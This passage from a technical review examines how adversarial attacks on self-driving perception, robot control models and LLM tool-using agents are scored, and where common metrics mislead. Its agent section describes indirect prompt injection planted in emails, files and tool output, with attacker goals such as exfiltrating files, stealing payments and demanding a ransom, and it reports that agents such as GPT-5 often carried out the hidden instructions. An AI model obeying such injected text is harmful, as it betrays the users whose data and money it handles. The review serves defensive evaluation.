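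The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLO v2, never found even a clean sign from more than 20 m away. By the same average, it missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. Between 10 m and 20 m, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

### What zero violations can establish

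Thirty runs without a violation don't prove that the violation rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 30 runs of each combination, the bound is about 9.5%. An attack that made the car run one stop sign in thirty would still produce no violations in 30 runs more than a third of the time. This bound also treats the three speeds as equivalent, although a faster car has to notice the sign from farther away. For the ten runs at a single speed, the bound is 26%. An evaluator who wanted to rule out a rate above 1% would need 299 runs without a violation.

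### Designing the attack around the car

Wang and colleagues then changed the attacks in two ways. The earlier attacks had trained their patterns on signs of all sizes equally, but a car approaching at constant speed doesn't see all sizes equally often. A sign of width L at distance D has a width of s = fL ÷ D in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. At speed v, the time during which the sign grows from s to s + ds is

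fL ÷ (v · s²) · ds

The sign therefore takes four times as long to grow from 50 to 51 pixels in the car's view as from 100 to 101. The new attacks were trained on each sign size in proportion to how long the car sees it.

The other change was to train only on the distances that matter. Once the car is too close to stop, hiding the sign makes no difference, and beyond a certain distance the detector can't see the sign anyway.

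The violation rate rose from zero to an average of 72% over six combinations of attack and speed (the paper's "around 70%" increase means percentage points). Matching the sizes alone raised the rate to 20%, and restricting the distances alone raised it to 28%. Against YOLO v5 at 35 mph, violations rose from 0% to 100%, while the detector's overall miss rate rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%. Miss rates alone would have made this look like a moderate improvement.

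These six combinations are the ones in which the car always stopped for a clean sign. The paper leaves the other three blank, which seems inconsistent with its earlier table, where the violation rate for clean signs is 0% at every speed.

The original attacks were harmful under some conditions. When the researchers limited braking to a gentler 3.4 m/s², the original attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those from Autoware, another open-source driving system. With braking at 6 m/s², it caused none with either. An existing attack that printed a pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of runs on average. So the finding of no violations holds for these signs and this car's brakes, but it doesn't show that hiding objects from a detector is generally safe.

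### A small error that caused hard braking

Zhang and colleagues' attack on trajectory prediction is an example of amplification. In one of their cases, an average deviation well below their 1.85 m threshold changed how the victim vehicle drove.

The attacker's car drove alongside the victim and strayed up to 0.5 m from its normal course over three seconds. This raised the average leftward error in the victim's forecast of the attacker's path from 0.18 m to 1.27 m, so the forecast crossed the victim's path as if the attacker were changing lanes. Zhang and colleagues calculated that Apollo's planning rules would make the victim brake at 12 m/s² to stop short of the crossing point. That exceeds the software's maximum for normal driving and, at about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, is more than ordinary tyres can usually deliver. A real car would presumably brake as hard as it could,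 with a high risk of being hit from behind.

After the researchers retrained the model to resist such attacks, the average error fell by 28% to 0.91 m and the necessary deceleration fell by half to 6 m/s². The two paths still crossed, but the car had more room to stop. The planner's response depended on where the paths crossed and how soon, which an average distance does not show.

This one case isn't enough to set a better threshold than 1.85 m, but it shows that evaluators shouldn't assume errors below that are harmless.

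### How far does the car leave the middle of its lane?

For cars that steer by detected lane markings, *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) measures movement on the road instead of errors in the image. The standard accuracy score for lane detection is the share of sampled points on a lane line that the model places within 20 pixels of their true position. A line counts as found if the model gets more than 85% of its points right, and the F1 score combines the share of real lines the model finds with the share of its detected lines that are real.

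These scores give a distant point the same weight as one just ahead of the car, although the nearer point matters more for steering. They can also penalise harmless errors. If a model shifts both lane lines but keeps them parallel to the real ones, the car may still stay in its lane.

Sato and Chen's end-to-end lateral deviation is the farthest that the car gets from the middle of the lane in a closed-loop simulation:

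E2E-LD = max |Lₜ − Cₜ| over all steps t up to T_E

Lₜ is the car's sideways position and Cₜ is the middle of the lane. They set T_E to 20 images, or one second.

Running a simulation for every test is slow, so they also defined a per-frame simulated lateral deviation. The car uses the model's output for one image only, then steers by the true middle of the lane for the remaining steps:

PSLD = (1/T_p) · max |L̃ₜ − Cₜ| over steps 1 to T_p

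L̃ₜ is the car's position in this shorter simulation, which measures how much harm one bad output does if every later output is perfect.

They attacked four lane-detection models with a patch on the road, 3.6 m wide and 36 m long, in 100 one-second scenes. These are the results under attack:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 score | End-to-end lateral deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.48 m |
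| UltraFast | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.72 m |

SCNN looks the most robust by accuracy and F1 score, but PolyLaneNet, which has the worst F1 score, kept the car closest to the middle of the lane. PolyLaneNet represents each line as a smooth curve, and in the paper's examples its lines stayed roughly parallel to the real ones, whereas the attack bent SCNN's lines sharply. Choosing a model by its accuracy under attack would have meant choosing SCNN, with which the car drifted 10 cm farther than with PolyLaneNet.

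Sato and Chen also measured how well each model's scores predicted the deviation from scene to scene. Under attack, five of the eight correlations for accuracy and F1 score were not statistically significant, and the strongest was only −0.28. The per-frame measure had correlations of 0.93 to 0.97, and it ranked the four models in the same order as the full simulation.

Without an attack, accuracy and F1 score had correlations of −0.55 to −0.65 with the deviation. A useful score should have a negative correlation, because high accuracy is good and a large deviation is bad, but the paper treats these results as a conflict between the scores and good driving. For three of the four models, accuracy predicted this deviation slightly better than the per-frame measure did. The case against the standard scores is that they stopped being informative under attack.

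Some of the agreement behind the correlations above 0.9 is built in, because the per-frame measure uses the same controller and the same model of the car's motion as the full simulation. For the attacked scenes, Sato and Chen also calculated the measure on images from the simulated attacked drive, so they had to run that drive first. It is less clear whether the measure would work as well on ordinary recorded images, where it would save the most time.

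### How much does the plan change?

Lateral deviation suits a car that only has to stay in its lane. For driving in general, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed to measure how much a detector's mistakes would change the car's plan. They trained a neural network to predict where a car will drive, given a map and the objects around it. For each of the next few seconds, the network returns a probability for every cell of a grid around the car. Their measure, planning KL divergence (PKL), compares these probabilities for the true objects with those for the detected ones:

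PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x at t+Δ | true objects) ‖ p(x at t+Δ | detected objects) )

x is the car's position, and the sum runs over the future times t+Δ. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two sets of probabilities P and Q:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) ÷ Q(x) )

PKL is zero if P and Q are the same. If the detector falsely detects a parked car well away from the road, the plan hardly changes and PKL stays near zero. The worst score found for one leading detector came from a false object directly in front of the car, which made the planner stop. An evaluator could adapt PKL to measure an attack by comparing the plan for the clean detections with the plan for the attacked ones.

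The result depends on the planner, and Philion and colleagues call theirs only one possible version. Suppose that at a junction a planner gives "go" a probability of 90% and "stop" 10%, and an invented pedestrian reverses these numbers. The divergence is

0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76

Suppose a more cautious planner initially gives each option 50%, and the same false pedestrian lowers "go" to 40%. The divergence is about 0.02, nearly ninety times smaller, even though the detector made the same mistake.

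PKL also measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm the change does. If an attack hides a real pedestrian who is crossing, and the probability of "stop" falls from 90% to 10%, the divergence is again 1.76. Driving into the pedestrian therefore gets the same score as stopping unnecessarily.

To check PKL against human judgement, the researchers asked online workers which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses, and with a standard detection score in 21%. The two measures disagreed in all 75 scenes, so the result favours PKL over that score but doesn't mean that PKL is right 79% of the time. Some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task.

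The method assumes that other road users don't react to the car during the few seconds of the forecast. This assumption is reasonable for a brief mistake, but it leaves out effects that build up in closed-loop driving.

### Do errors on recordings predict driving?

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how much those effects matter for forecasts. Without attacking the models, they ran eight prediction models in a traffic simulator, each with two planners, and scored the resulting driving for safety, comfort and efficiency.

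A model's average displacement error (ADE) on recorded data did not correlate significantly with its driving score. With the more sophisticated planner, models with larger errors tended to drive better, though with so few models this could be chance. When ADE was measured during the simulated drives instead, smaller errors went with better driving.

The difference comes from feedback, which recordings lack. In the simulator, a forecast changes what the car does, other drivers react, and the predictor must then forecast those reactions. Tran and colleagues attribute 77.0% of the mismatch between forecast error on recordings and driving performance to this feedback for the simpler planner, and 70.3% for the other. If the mismatch is measured as the distance from a perfect correlation of −1, their figures imply that the correlation changed from about 0 to −0.77 for the simpler planner and from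 +0.65 to −0.51 for the other.

The predictor's speed also mattered. When the simulation didn't pause for slow models, a rule that predicts every car will keep its velocity scored 0.753, and the neural network LaneGCN scored 0.637. The rule took 1 millisecond per forecast and LaneGCN took 24. With thirty times as long to plan, the gap shrank, with the rule scoring 0.761 and LaneGCN 0.742. An attack could therefore make a car drive worse just by slowing its predictor down, without changing any forecasts.

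More recent results for recorded data are less discouraging. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 15 Beijing junctions and 800 scenes of real traffic in the CARLA simulator. They tested end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into a trajectory or controls. The open-loop error below is the average distance from the recorded trajectory, and the driving score runs from 0 to 100.

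| Model | Open-loop error | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 m | 62.29 |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 60.98 |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 77.62 |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 48.47 |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 29.01 |

AD-MLP, which relies on the car's own past motion, ranks last in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. It had done well in open-loop tests on nuScenes, an older dataset in which most of the driving is fairly straight. Yu and colleagues conclude that open-loop scores are informative if the scenes are difficult enough.

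Their table supports this only for large differences. Across all five models, the rank correlation between a small error and a high driving score is 0.70. Among the three best models, whose errors differ by less than 0.2 m, it is −0.50. An attack that raised a model's open-loop error from 1 m to 8 m would probably ruin its driving, but we could infer little about its driving from a rise from 0.9 m to 1.1 m. The other traffic in these tests followed its recorded course, so even the closed-loop scores leave out how it would react to the car.

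Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared scenes instead of models. They ran three prediction models with one planner in 9,059 scenes. They reversed the sign of ADE so that a higher number meant a better forecast. Reversed ADE had correlations of −0.34 to −0.40 with the driving score, so the car tended to drive better in scenes where its forecasts were worse.

In these results, larger forecast errors in metres went with higher efficiency scores, more likely because fast-moving traffic produces both than because bad forecasts help. A test of an attack can avoid this problem by running the same scene with and without the attack, so that traffic starts at the same speed in both runs.

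Da and colleagues proposed a score that changes with the scene:

score = P · spread + (1 − P) · (−ADE)

P is a neural network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical, and "spread" measures how widely the model's forecasts differ. The reasoning is that a planner needs forecasts of everything that might happen at a busy junction, but just an accurate forecast on an empty road. The score's correlation with driving results was +0.18 to +0.27. The sign is as expected, but the score accounts for only 3% to 7% of the variation between scenes, so it can't replace a driving test.

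### Attacks on cars that respond

*Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) combines the attack and the feedback. The attacker is another car, so the attack changes the traffic rather than the pixels. The program first runs a recorded traffic scene and logs where the tested model drives. A prediction model then generates 32 trajectories for a nearby car, and the program selects one that is plausible, smooth and likely to cause an early collision. The nearby car follows that trajectory in a second run. An image generator produces the camera views in both runs.

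These are the results over 500 scenes:

| Measure (higher is better) | UniAD, normal traffic | UniAD, adversarial car | VAD, normal traffic | VAD, adversarial car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| Staying on the road | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| Comfort | 0.798 | 0.747 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Scenes completed | 86.7% | 39.8% | 80.6% | 40.8% |
| Driving score | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |

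The driving scores fell by nearly half, almost entirely because of collisions and unfinished scenes. An evaluator who measured only comfort and road-keeping would have seen hardly any effect.

The driving models may not be to blame for the whole drop. UniAD's object-detection score was 18.46 on the generated images, compared with 37.93 on the original photographs. Both runs used generated images, so poor image quality alone doesn't explain the drop, but it may have made the attacking car harder to see. The formula for choosing the attacking car's trajectory also doesn't test whether the victim could have escaped, so some collisions may have been unavoidable and, as with the blocked corridor, wouldn't be evidence of a weak planner.

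*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps an attacking trajectory only if it would hit the car on its recorded course and the program can find a way for the car to avoid it. The escape must stay on the road, miss other traffic and respect the limits of the car's motion. The program found at least one such attack in 119 of 150 scenes. Driving models trained further on these attacks had open-loop collision rates 8.6% to 12.5% lower on similar attacks than models trained further on ordinary scenes. The researchers also found that this training can improve closed-loop driving. The program checks only a limited set of escapes, so it may discard some attacks that a skilled driver could avoid. But a collision in the remaining scenes is much better evidence against the driving model, because the program had found an escape.

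Attacks on camera images can also severely degrade driving in closed-loop tests. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, attacked Transfuser and Interfuser, two driving models that combine cameras with laser range sensors. They simulated sound waves that blur the picture, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips, and small pixel changes that make a detector report objects that aren't there. The driving score fell by up to 99%, even though the laser sensors still worked normally.

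Sahu and colleagues report that attacks could cause catastrophic failures without affecting every image. The cameras delivered 20 images per second, and in some tests the attacker altered only every fourth or every eleventh. In the stop-sign tests, by contrast, the tracker would have kept the sign in memory through gaps much longer than one image. How well a car withstands brief errors seems to depend on what its software does between one image and the next, which can't be measured by testing single images.

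The 99% figure comes from a single 1,130 m route with dense traffic, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic violations, so a car that stops almost immediately and a car that finishes after a series of crashes can both score near zero.

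## How is an attack scored on robots and software agents that follow language instructions?

The driving models in the last section had much the same task, which was to follow the road without hitting anything. Other robots get a new task with each written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove". If an attack makes one of these robots put the bowl on the plate instead, the robot may still move smoothly and hit nothing, but it has done the wrong task.

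Vision-language-action (VLA) models, such as OpenVLA-OFT from the earlier patch experiments, control robots that follow language instructions. A VLA model takes the instruction and the current camera images and returns one or more movements for the arm and gripper. The robot carries out some or all of them, takes new images, and runs the model again with the same instruction. A task can take several hundred movements.

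A robot told to put a bowl on a stove can grip either side of the rim, lift the bowl high or low, and pause on the way. Because many sequences of movements are correct, testers usually check only the final state, in this case whether the bowl is on the stove.

### Task failure and deviation from the path

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put a ball with an adversarial pattern, 3 cm in radius, in view of a simulated robot's cameras. They measured how far the success rate fell, and also how far the arm strayed from its clean path:

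TD = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖aₜ − cₜ‖ ÷ ‖c_T − c₀‖

Here aₜ and cₜ are the gripper's positions in the attacked and clean runs. This "trajectory discrepancy" is the average displacement error divided by a length, so that testers can compare large and small movements. The paper describes that length as the total length of the trajectory, but the formula uses the straight-line distance from its start to its end. For example, an arm that picks up a bottle, shakes it and puts it down again might travel 1 m and finish 10 cm from where it started. An attack that displaces the gripper by 5 cm on average would then score 0.5 by the formula and 0.05 by the description.

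A larger deviation also didn't mean more failures. Yang and colleagues made several versions of the pattern, each with a different aim. These are the results for a model called RDT on uncluttered tables:

| Aim of the pattern | Fall in success rate | Trajectory discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Make the task fail | 14.8 points | 0.08 |
| Move the arm off its path | 11.4 points | 0.16 |
| Both, and make the arm shake | 32.3 points | 0.19 |

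The pattern designed to move the arm moved it twice as far as the pattern designed to cause failures, but caused fewer failures. The same was true on cluttered tables and for a second model, Pi0.

The fall in success rate can't exceed the clean success rate, so it can make an attack look weak on a task the robot already does badly. On cluttered tables, RDT's success at adjusting a bottle fell from 73% to 5%, and its success at putting an object in a cabinet fell from 20% to 1%. The robot lost 93% of its successes in the first task and 95% in the second. Yang and colleagues call the first task especially vulnerable and the second relatively resilient because they compare the falls in percentage points, which were 68 and 19. The study also didn't test a plain ball of the same size, so the extra object on the table may account for some of the fall.

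*BadWAM* (2026) attacks robot models that choose actions and also predict upcoming camera images. Its main measure is task success, and a secondary measure is the distance between clean and attacked actions. It also divides the change in the actions by the change in the predicted images. A high ratio means that the attack changed the robot's actions a lot but hardly changed its predictions, so someone who monitored only the predictions could miss it.

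### Ending where the attacker chose

A robot that freezes and a robot that puts the bowl exactly where the attacker wants it both count as failures. To tell them apart, evaluators need a targeted rule. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied an attacker who can change only the instruction, and only slightly. In their example, the user wants the bowl on the stove, and the attacker changes the instruction to "put the bowl on the staove" so that the robot puts it on the plate. An attack succeeds if it meets three conditions:

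1. The changed instruction is admissible. It must be readable, differ from the original by at most 12 character edits, still read as the original command, and not mention the attacker's target.
2. The final state is the one the attacker chose.
3. The original task has failed.

The first condition, the perturbation budget, rules out simply telling the robot to use the plate. The third excludes final states that satisfy both the user and the attacker.

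The researchers tested nine VLA models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. The success rate was above 90% for seven of them, and the median attack changed between two and six characters. Four of the nine are shown here:

| Model | Original task failed | Attacker's target reached | All three conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| OpenVLA | 94.6% | 93.2% | 91.8% |
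| Octo | 91.5% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| VLA-0 | 84.4% | 83.7% | 82.8% |

An untargeted evaluation would report only the first column. Its values are only a few points higher than those in the last column, so nearly every robot that failed did what the attacker wanted. This is much stronger evidence that the attacker controls the robot than a high failure rate alone. On one group of tasks, the full attack redirected π0.5 in 95.1% of cases, while random misspellings within the same limits redirected it in only 11.7%.

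These rates cover only cases in which the robot completed both the original task and the attacker's task when asked directly to do each. This restriction is sensible, because a robot that can't put a bowl on a plate can't be redirected to do so, but it makes the rates higher than they would be over all cases. OpenVLA completed the attacker's task in only 69.4% of cases when asked directly, so the 91.8% rate corresponds to at most about 64% of all cases tried.

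The researchers gave each attack only one final run, and they fixed the random seed for the four models that choose their movements partly at random. The results therefore don't show how often the same misspelling would work with other seeds. A spelling corrector cut the attack's success rate against π0.5 from 95.1% to 31.8%, so the threat also depends on how the text is processed before it reaches the model.

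### Why recorded images are not enough

A quicker, open-loop test would give the model the changed instruction with images recorded during a clean run and measure how much its movements changed. Puthumanaillam and colleagues argue that this misses the situations the changed instruction leads to, much as open-loop driving tests miss the effects of feedback.

Their experiments support this. When they chose misspellings by each one's score on a fixed set of images, 54.8% of attacks on π0.5 succeeded, and the rate rose to 95.1% when they also used images from the attacked runs. But another version that didn't add images from attacked runs reached 79.3%, so adding them may not explain the whole gap.

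They also prove a limit on how differences at each step add up. The proof compares the attacked rollout with a reference rollout that starts in the same state and reaches the attacker's target. Let δₖ be the distance between the two robots' states after k steps. Let εₖ be the difference between the attacked robot's next action and the action that the reference controller would take in the same state. The proof needs three constants:

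- L_s limits how much of an existing gap between the states remains after one step, if both robots take the same action.
- L_u limits how far apart the robots end up for each unit of difference between their actions.
- L_r limits how much the reference controller changes its action for each unit of change in the state.

After one step, the gap is at most

δₖ₊₁ ≤ L_s · δₖ + L_u · (difference between the two robots' actions)

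The actions differ for two reasons. The attack has changed the instruction, which contributes εₖ, and the robots are in different states, which contributes at most L_r · δₖ. Substituting these gives

δₖ₊₁ ≤ α · δₖ + L_u · εₖ, where α = L_s + L_u · L_r

Both robots start in the same state, so δ₀ = 0. Then δ₁ is at most L_u · ε₀, and δ₂ is at most L_u · (α · ε₀ + ε₁). After K steps,

δ_K ≤ L_u · Σₖ α^(K−1−k) · εₖ, with k running from 0 to K − 1

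Each step multiplies the earlier differences by α. If α is below 1, the robot's motion tends to correct old errors, and if it is above 1, old errors grow. Here is the limit after ten steps, with L_u = 1:

| α | 1 cm of difference at every step | 1 cm at the first step only | 1 cm at the last step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 cm | 0.13 cm | 1 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 1.2 | 26 cm | 5.2 cm | 1 cm |

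Averaging the differences over all steps would give the last two columns the same score. But with α = 1.2, an early difference can matter five times as much as a late one.

The limit can also guarantee that an attack succeeds. Suppose the bowl counts as on the plate if it lands within 5 cm of where the reference rollout puts it. With α = 0.8 and a difference of 1 cm at every step, the final gap is at most 4.5 cm, so the attack must reach its target. With α = 1, the limit is 10 cm, so the attack may still work but isn't guaranteed to.

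The constants are hard to justify for a real robot arm. A millimetre's difference in position can determine whether a gripper catches the rim of a bowl or misses it, and no moderate value of L_s can account for such a sudden change in outcome. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may hold only in parts of a task without these sudden changes.

### Giving credit for delay

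A check of the final state ignores how long the robot took. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, report both a plain success rate, which is the share of attacked runs that fail, and a normalised one that also counts delays. In the normalised rate, a failed run scores 1. A run that finishes scores

max(0, T_attack − T_clean) ÷ (T_max + 1 − T_clean)

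where T_attack and T_clean are the numbers of steps the robot needed with and without the attack, and T_max is the number allowed. Suppose the robot normally takes 100 steps, the limit is 220, and the attack slows it to 160. The score is 60 ÷ 121, or about 0.5. The extra 1 in the formula keeps a run that finishes on the last permitted step just below the score for failure. The score also depends on the time limit. If the limit were 520 steps, the same delay would score only 0.14.

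The attacker sees only the first few images of a run, then has to design one fixed patch for the rest of it. These are some of the results for OpenVLA on LIBERO's long tasks, where UADA and UPA are older attacks:

| Attack | Images seen | Plain success rate | Normalised success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | 10 | 12.0% | 73.3% |
| UPA | 20 | 42.7% | 73.1% |
| The study's own | 10 | 71.0% | 92.8% |

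UADA and UPA have equal normalised rates, although UPA made the robot fail more than three times as often. UADA matched UPA's rate by also slowing the robot down. The runs that finished under UADA used about 70% of the spare time on average. Whether a slow robot is nearly as bad as one that fails depends on the job, so the normalised rate is informative only alongside the plain failure rate.

Neither rate subtracts failures that happen without an attack, and the study doesn't report those for its simulated tests. In the tests by Puthumanaillam and colleagues, OpenVLA failed 46.3% of the long tasks without an attack, so its 12.0% failure rate on them under UADA is oddly low. Wang and colleagues may have left out runs that fail without an attack, since their formula needs the time an unattacked run takes to finish.

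They do give clean rates for a real arm, which they tested 50 times per condition with a printed patch. Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The plain rule gives attack success rates of 88% and 92%, which makes the second task look more vulnerable, even though the attack lowered success by 60 points on the first task and only 50 on the second.

### Software agents and hidden instructions

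A software agent is a language model that does a job by calling tools, for example to search the user's email or transfer money. The result of each call affects the next one, so the sequence of calls is a rollout too. The attacker usually can't change the user's request, but can hide instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. This is called indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking.

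Evaluators have to keep track of two goals, the user's and the attacker's. *RAISED* (2026) defines three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of clean runs in which the agent completes the user's task.
- **Utility under attack** is the same share for runs that contain an injection.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of runs with an injection in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

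*RAISED* recommends reporting all three, because an agent that stops working early gives the attacker fewer chances and so looks safe. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, found an example of this. They gave 19 language models 40 computer tasks and planted 56 different attacks in files, settings and program output. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded. These are the results for four of the models:

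| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 94.3% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 63.3% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 52.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 42.5% | 3.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest attack success rate, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against calling it robust because many of its runs stopped at a spending limit. GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 have the same attack success rate, but the attacks hardly affected GPT-5-Nano's work, while they lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's utility by more than 22 points.

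GPT-5, by contrast, had slightly higher utility under attack than without one. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs and the attacker's in 26.3%, so it must have completed both in at least 20.6%. In those runs, a user who checked only whether their own task was done would not have noticed the attack. GPT-5 often treated the hidden instructions as a necessary part of the job.

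### What counts as a successful injection?

The 19.6% average comes from a language model that read a record of each run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions. Nguyen and colleagues also used a program that checked for specific evidence, such as a stolen file or a changed password, which gave 15.4%. The language model's rate was higher than the program's for Llama-3.2-3B (29.9% against 16.2%) but lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.2% against 11.4%). In a comparison with human reviewers, the language model tended to miss successful attacks, and a panel of three models matched the reviewers' judgments much more closely.

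Attacks can also succeed partially. *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of simulated runs, assumes an attacker who wants the agent to take at least one action that serves the attack. According to *DriftNet* (2026), the collection includes agents that obey the attacker for the rest of the run, agents that obey for one or two steps and then recover, and agents that continue their work and obey several steps later. A rule that requires only one such action scores all three the same. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), the WASP tests of web agents count partial progress towards the attacker's goal separately from reaching it.

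An attack can also fail because the agent never reads the hidden text. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) checked this in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated offices, banks and travel services. Of 2,592 runs with an injection, the agent saw the hidden text in only 1,089. The other 58% don't test whether the agent would have resisted. The agent met both the user's goal and the attacker's in 186 runs. That is 7% of all runs, or 17% of the runs in which the agent saw the text, if all 186 were among them.

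This may also explain a result in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026). An attack counted as successful if text chosen by the attacker appeared in one of the agent's later tool calls. The success rate was 60% when the injection was in the result of the first call, 20% for the second, 10% for the third, and zero for the fourth and fifth. The study treats only the first three positions as part of the agent's normal sequence, so the agent may have finished before it reached an injection in the last two. With 20 runs per position, the zeros are also compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

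### Comparing sequences of tool calls

Evaluators can also compare the attacked sequence of calls with a clean one. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of calls that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, converts it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer sequence)

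This version compares only the names of the tools. *AgentLTL* (2026) also compares their arguments (the details passed to a tool, such as the recipient of a payment). It counts 1 for an added, missing or wrong tool and 0.5 for the right tool with different arguments.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. In the clean run, the agent searches the email, reads the invoice and pays the supplier. Three other runs each differ from this by one call:

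| Run | Edit distance (names only) | Similarity | Distance with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the bank balance before paying | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Forwards the inbox to a stranger before paying | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Pays the attacker instead of the supplier | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The balance check is harmless and the forwarded inbox is serious, but they get the same scores. The stolen payment counts as a perfect match if the measure ignores arguments, and as the smallest change of the three if it includes them.

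Other measures relax the comparison. *GeoAgentBench* (2026) has separate scores for using the right tools in any order, using them in the right order, and matching the reference exactly from the start. *AuditKIT* (2026) accepts several reference sequences and scores the run against the best match. This helps when there are several good ways to do a task, as in a setting described in *CostBench* (2025), where every sequence that reaches the goal has the same expected cost. But none of these measures considers what a call does, so none can score forwarding the inbox as worse than checking the balance unless someone has listed the balance check as acceptable.

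Sequences also vary without an attack. Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. The average similarity between runs of the same task was 0.87 for the sequences and 0.69, on a similar scale, for the arguments. A sequence similarity of 0.85 after an attack would therefore be unremarkable.

Yagubyan found that differences in the choice of tools were associated with more mistakes, but differences in the arguments were not, and these were mostly different wordings of searches or messages. The finding about arguments shouldn't be applied to attacks, because an attacker can do harm by changing only an argument, such as the recipient of a payment.

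The size of the change to the input can be just as misleading. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered the tools available to one model, Hunyuan-3-High, in 67 ways. Larger changes did not cause larger losses, and the smallest kind, a new description for an existing tool, did the most damage. This is a small test, since the model completed only 16 of the 25 original tasks.

### Reporting results task by task

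The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, argues that an overall success rate hides too much. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The attacker wanted the agent to do one of five things:

- send a harmless email to a stranger
- download and run a malicious program
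- send a stranger a login code
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent email, and demand a ransom

The average success rate was 57%, but this average gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand. The file theft had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that it still deserves attention because the damage would be so great. The attack that got the agent to run a malicious program often succeeded and could enable many others. An agent could lower its average attack success rate by refusing more of the harmless emails, even while becoming more likely to run the program.

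The average attack success rate also depends on which tasks and attacks are included. Nguyen and colleagues tested defences on a selection where their agents were most vulnerable. Without a defence, the attack success rate on this selection was 58.2%, about three times the 19.6% for the whole set.

CAISI then tried each attack 25 times, because an agent may resist an injection once and obey it the next time. The average rate of success at least once rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, the average would have risen to nearly 100%. The 57% average must therefore include some attacks with a very low chance of success on each attempt.

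The rate also rises when attackers tailor their attacks to the model. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time in AgentDojo's simulated office. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model, and the best of them worked 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used to develop it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The results therefore understate how often the agents obeyed the attackers. Competitors still found at least one successful attack on every model, as CAISI notes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

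The competition's overall success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Competitors made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. But competitors saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and the success rate among the 67,634 they submitted was 12.8%. Both rates depend on the competitors' skill and persistence as well as on the models.

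## Which states could an attacker force a system into?

A competition like the one just described can show that a model is vulnerable, but not that it is safe. The worst result testers have found is only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause, because a better attack may work where theirs failed, as CAISI's tailored attacks did.

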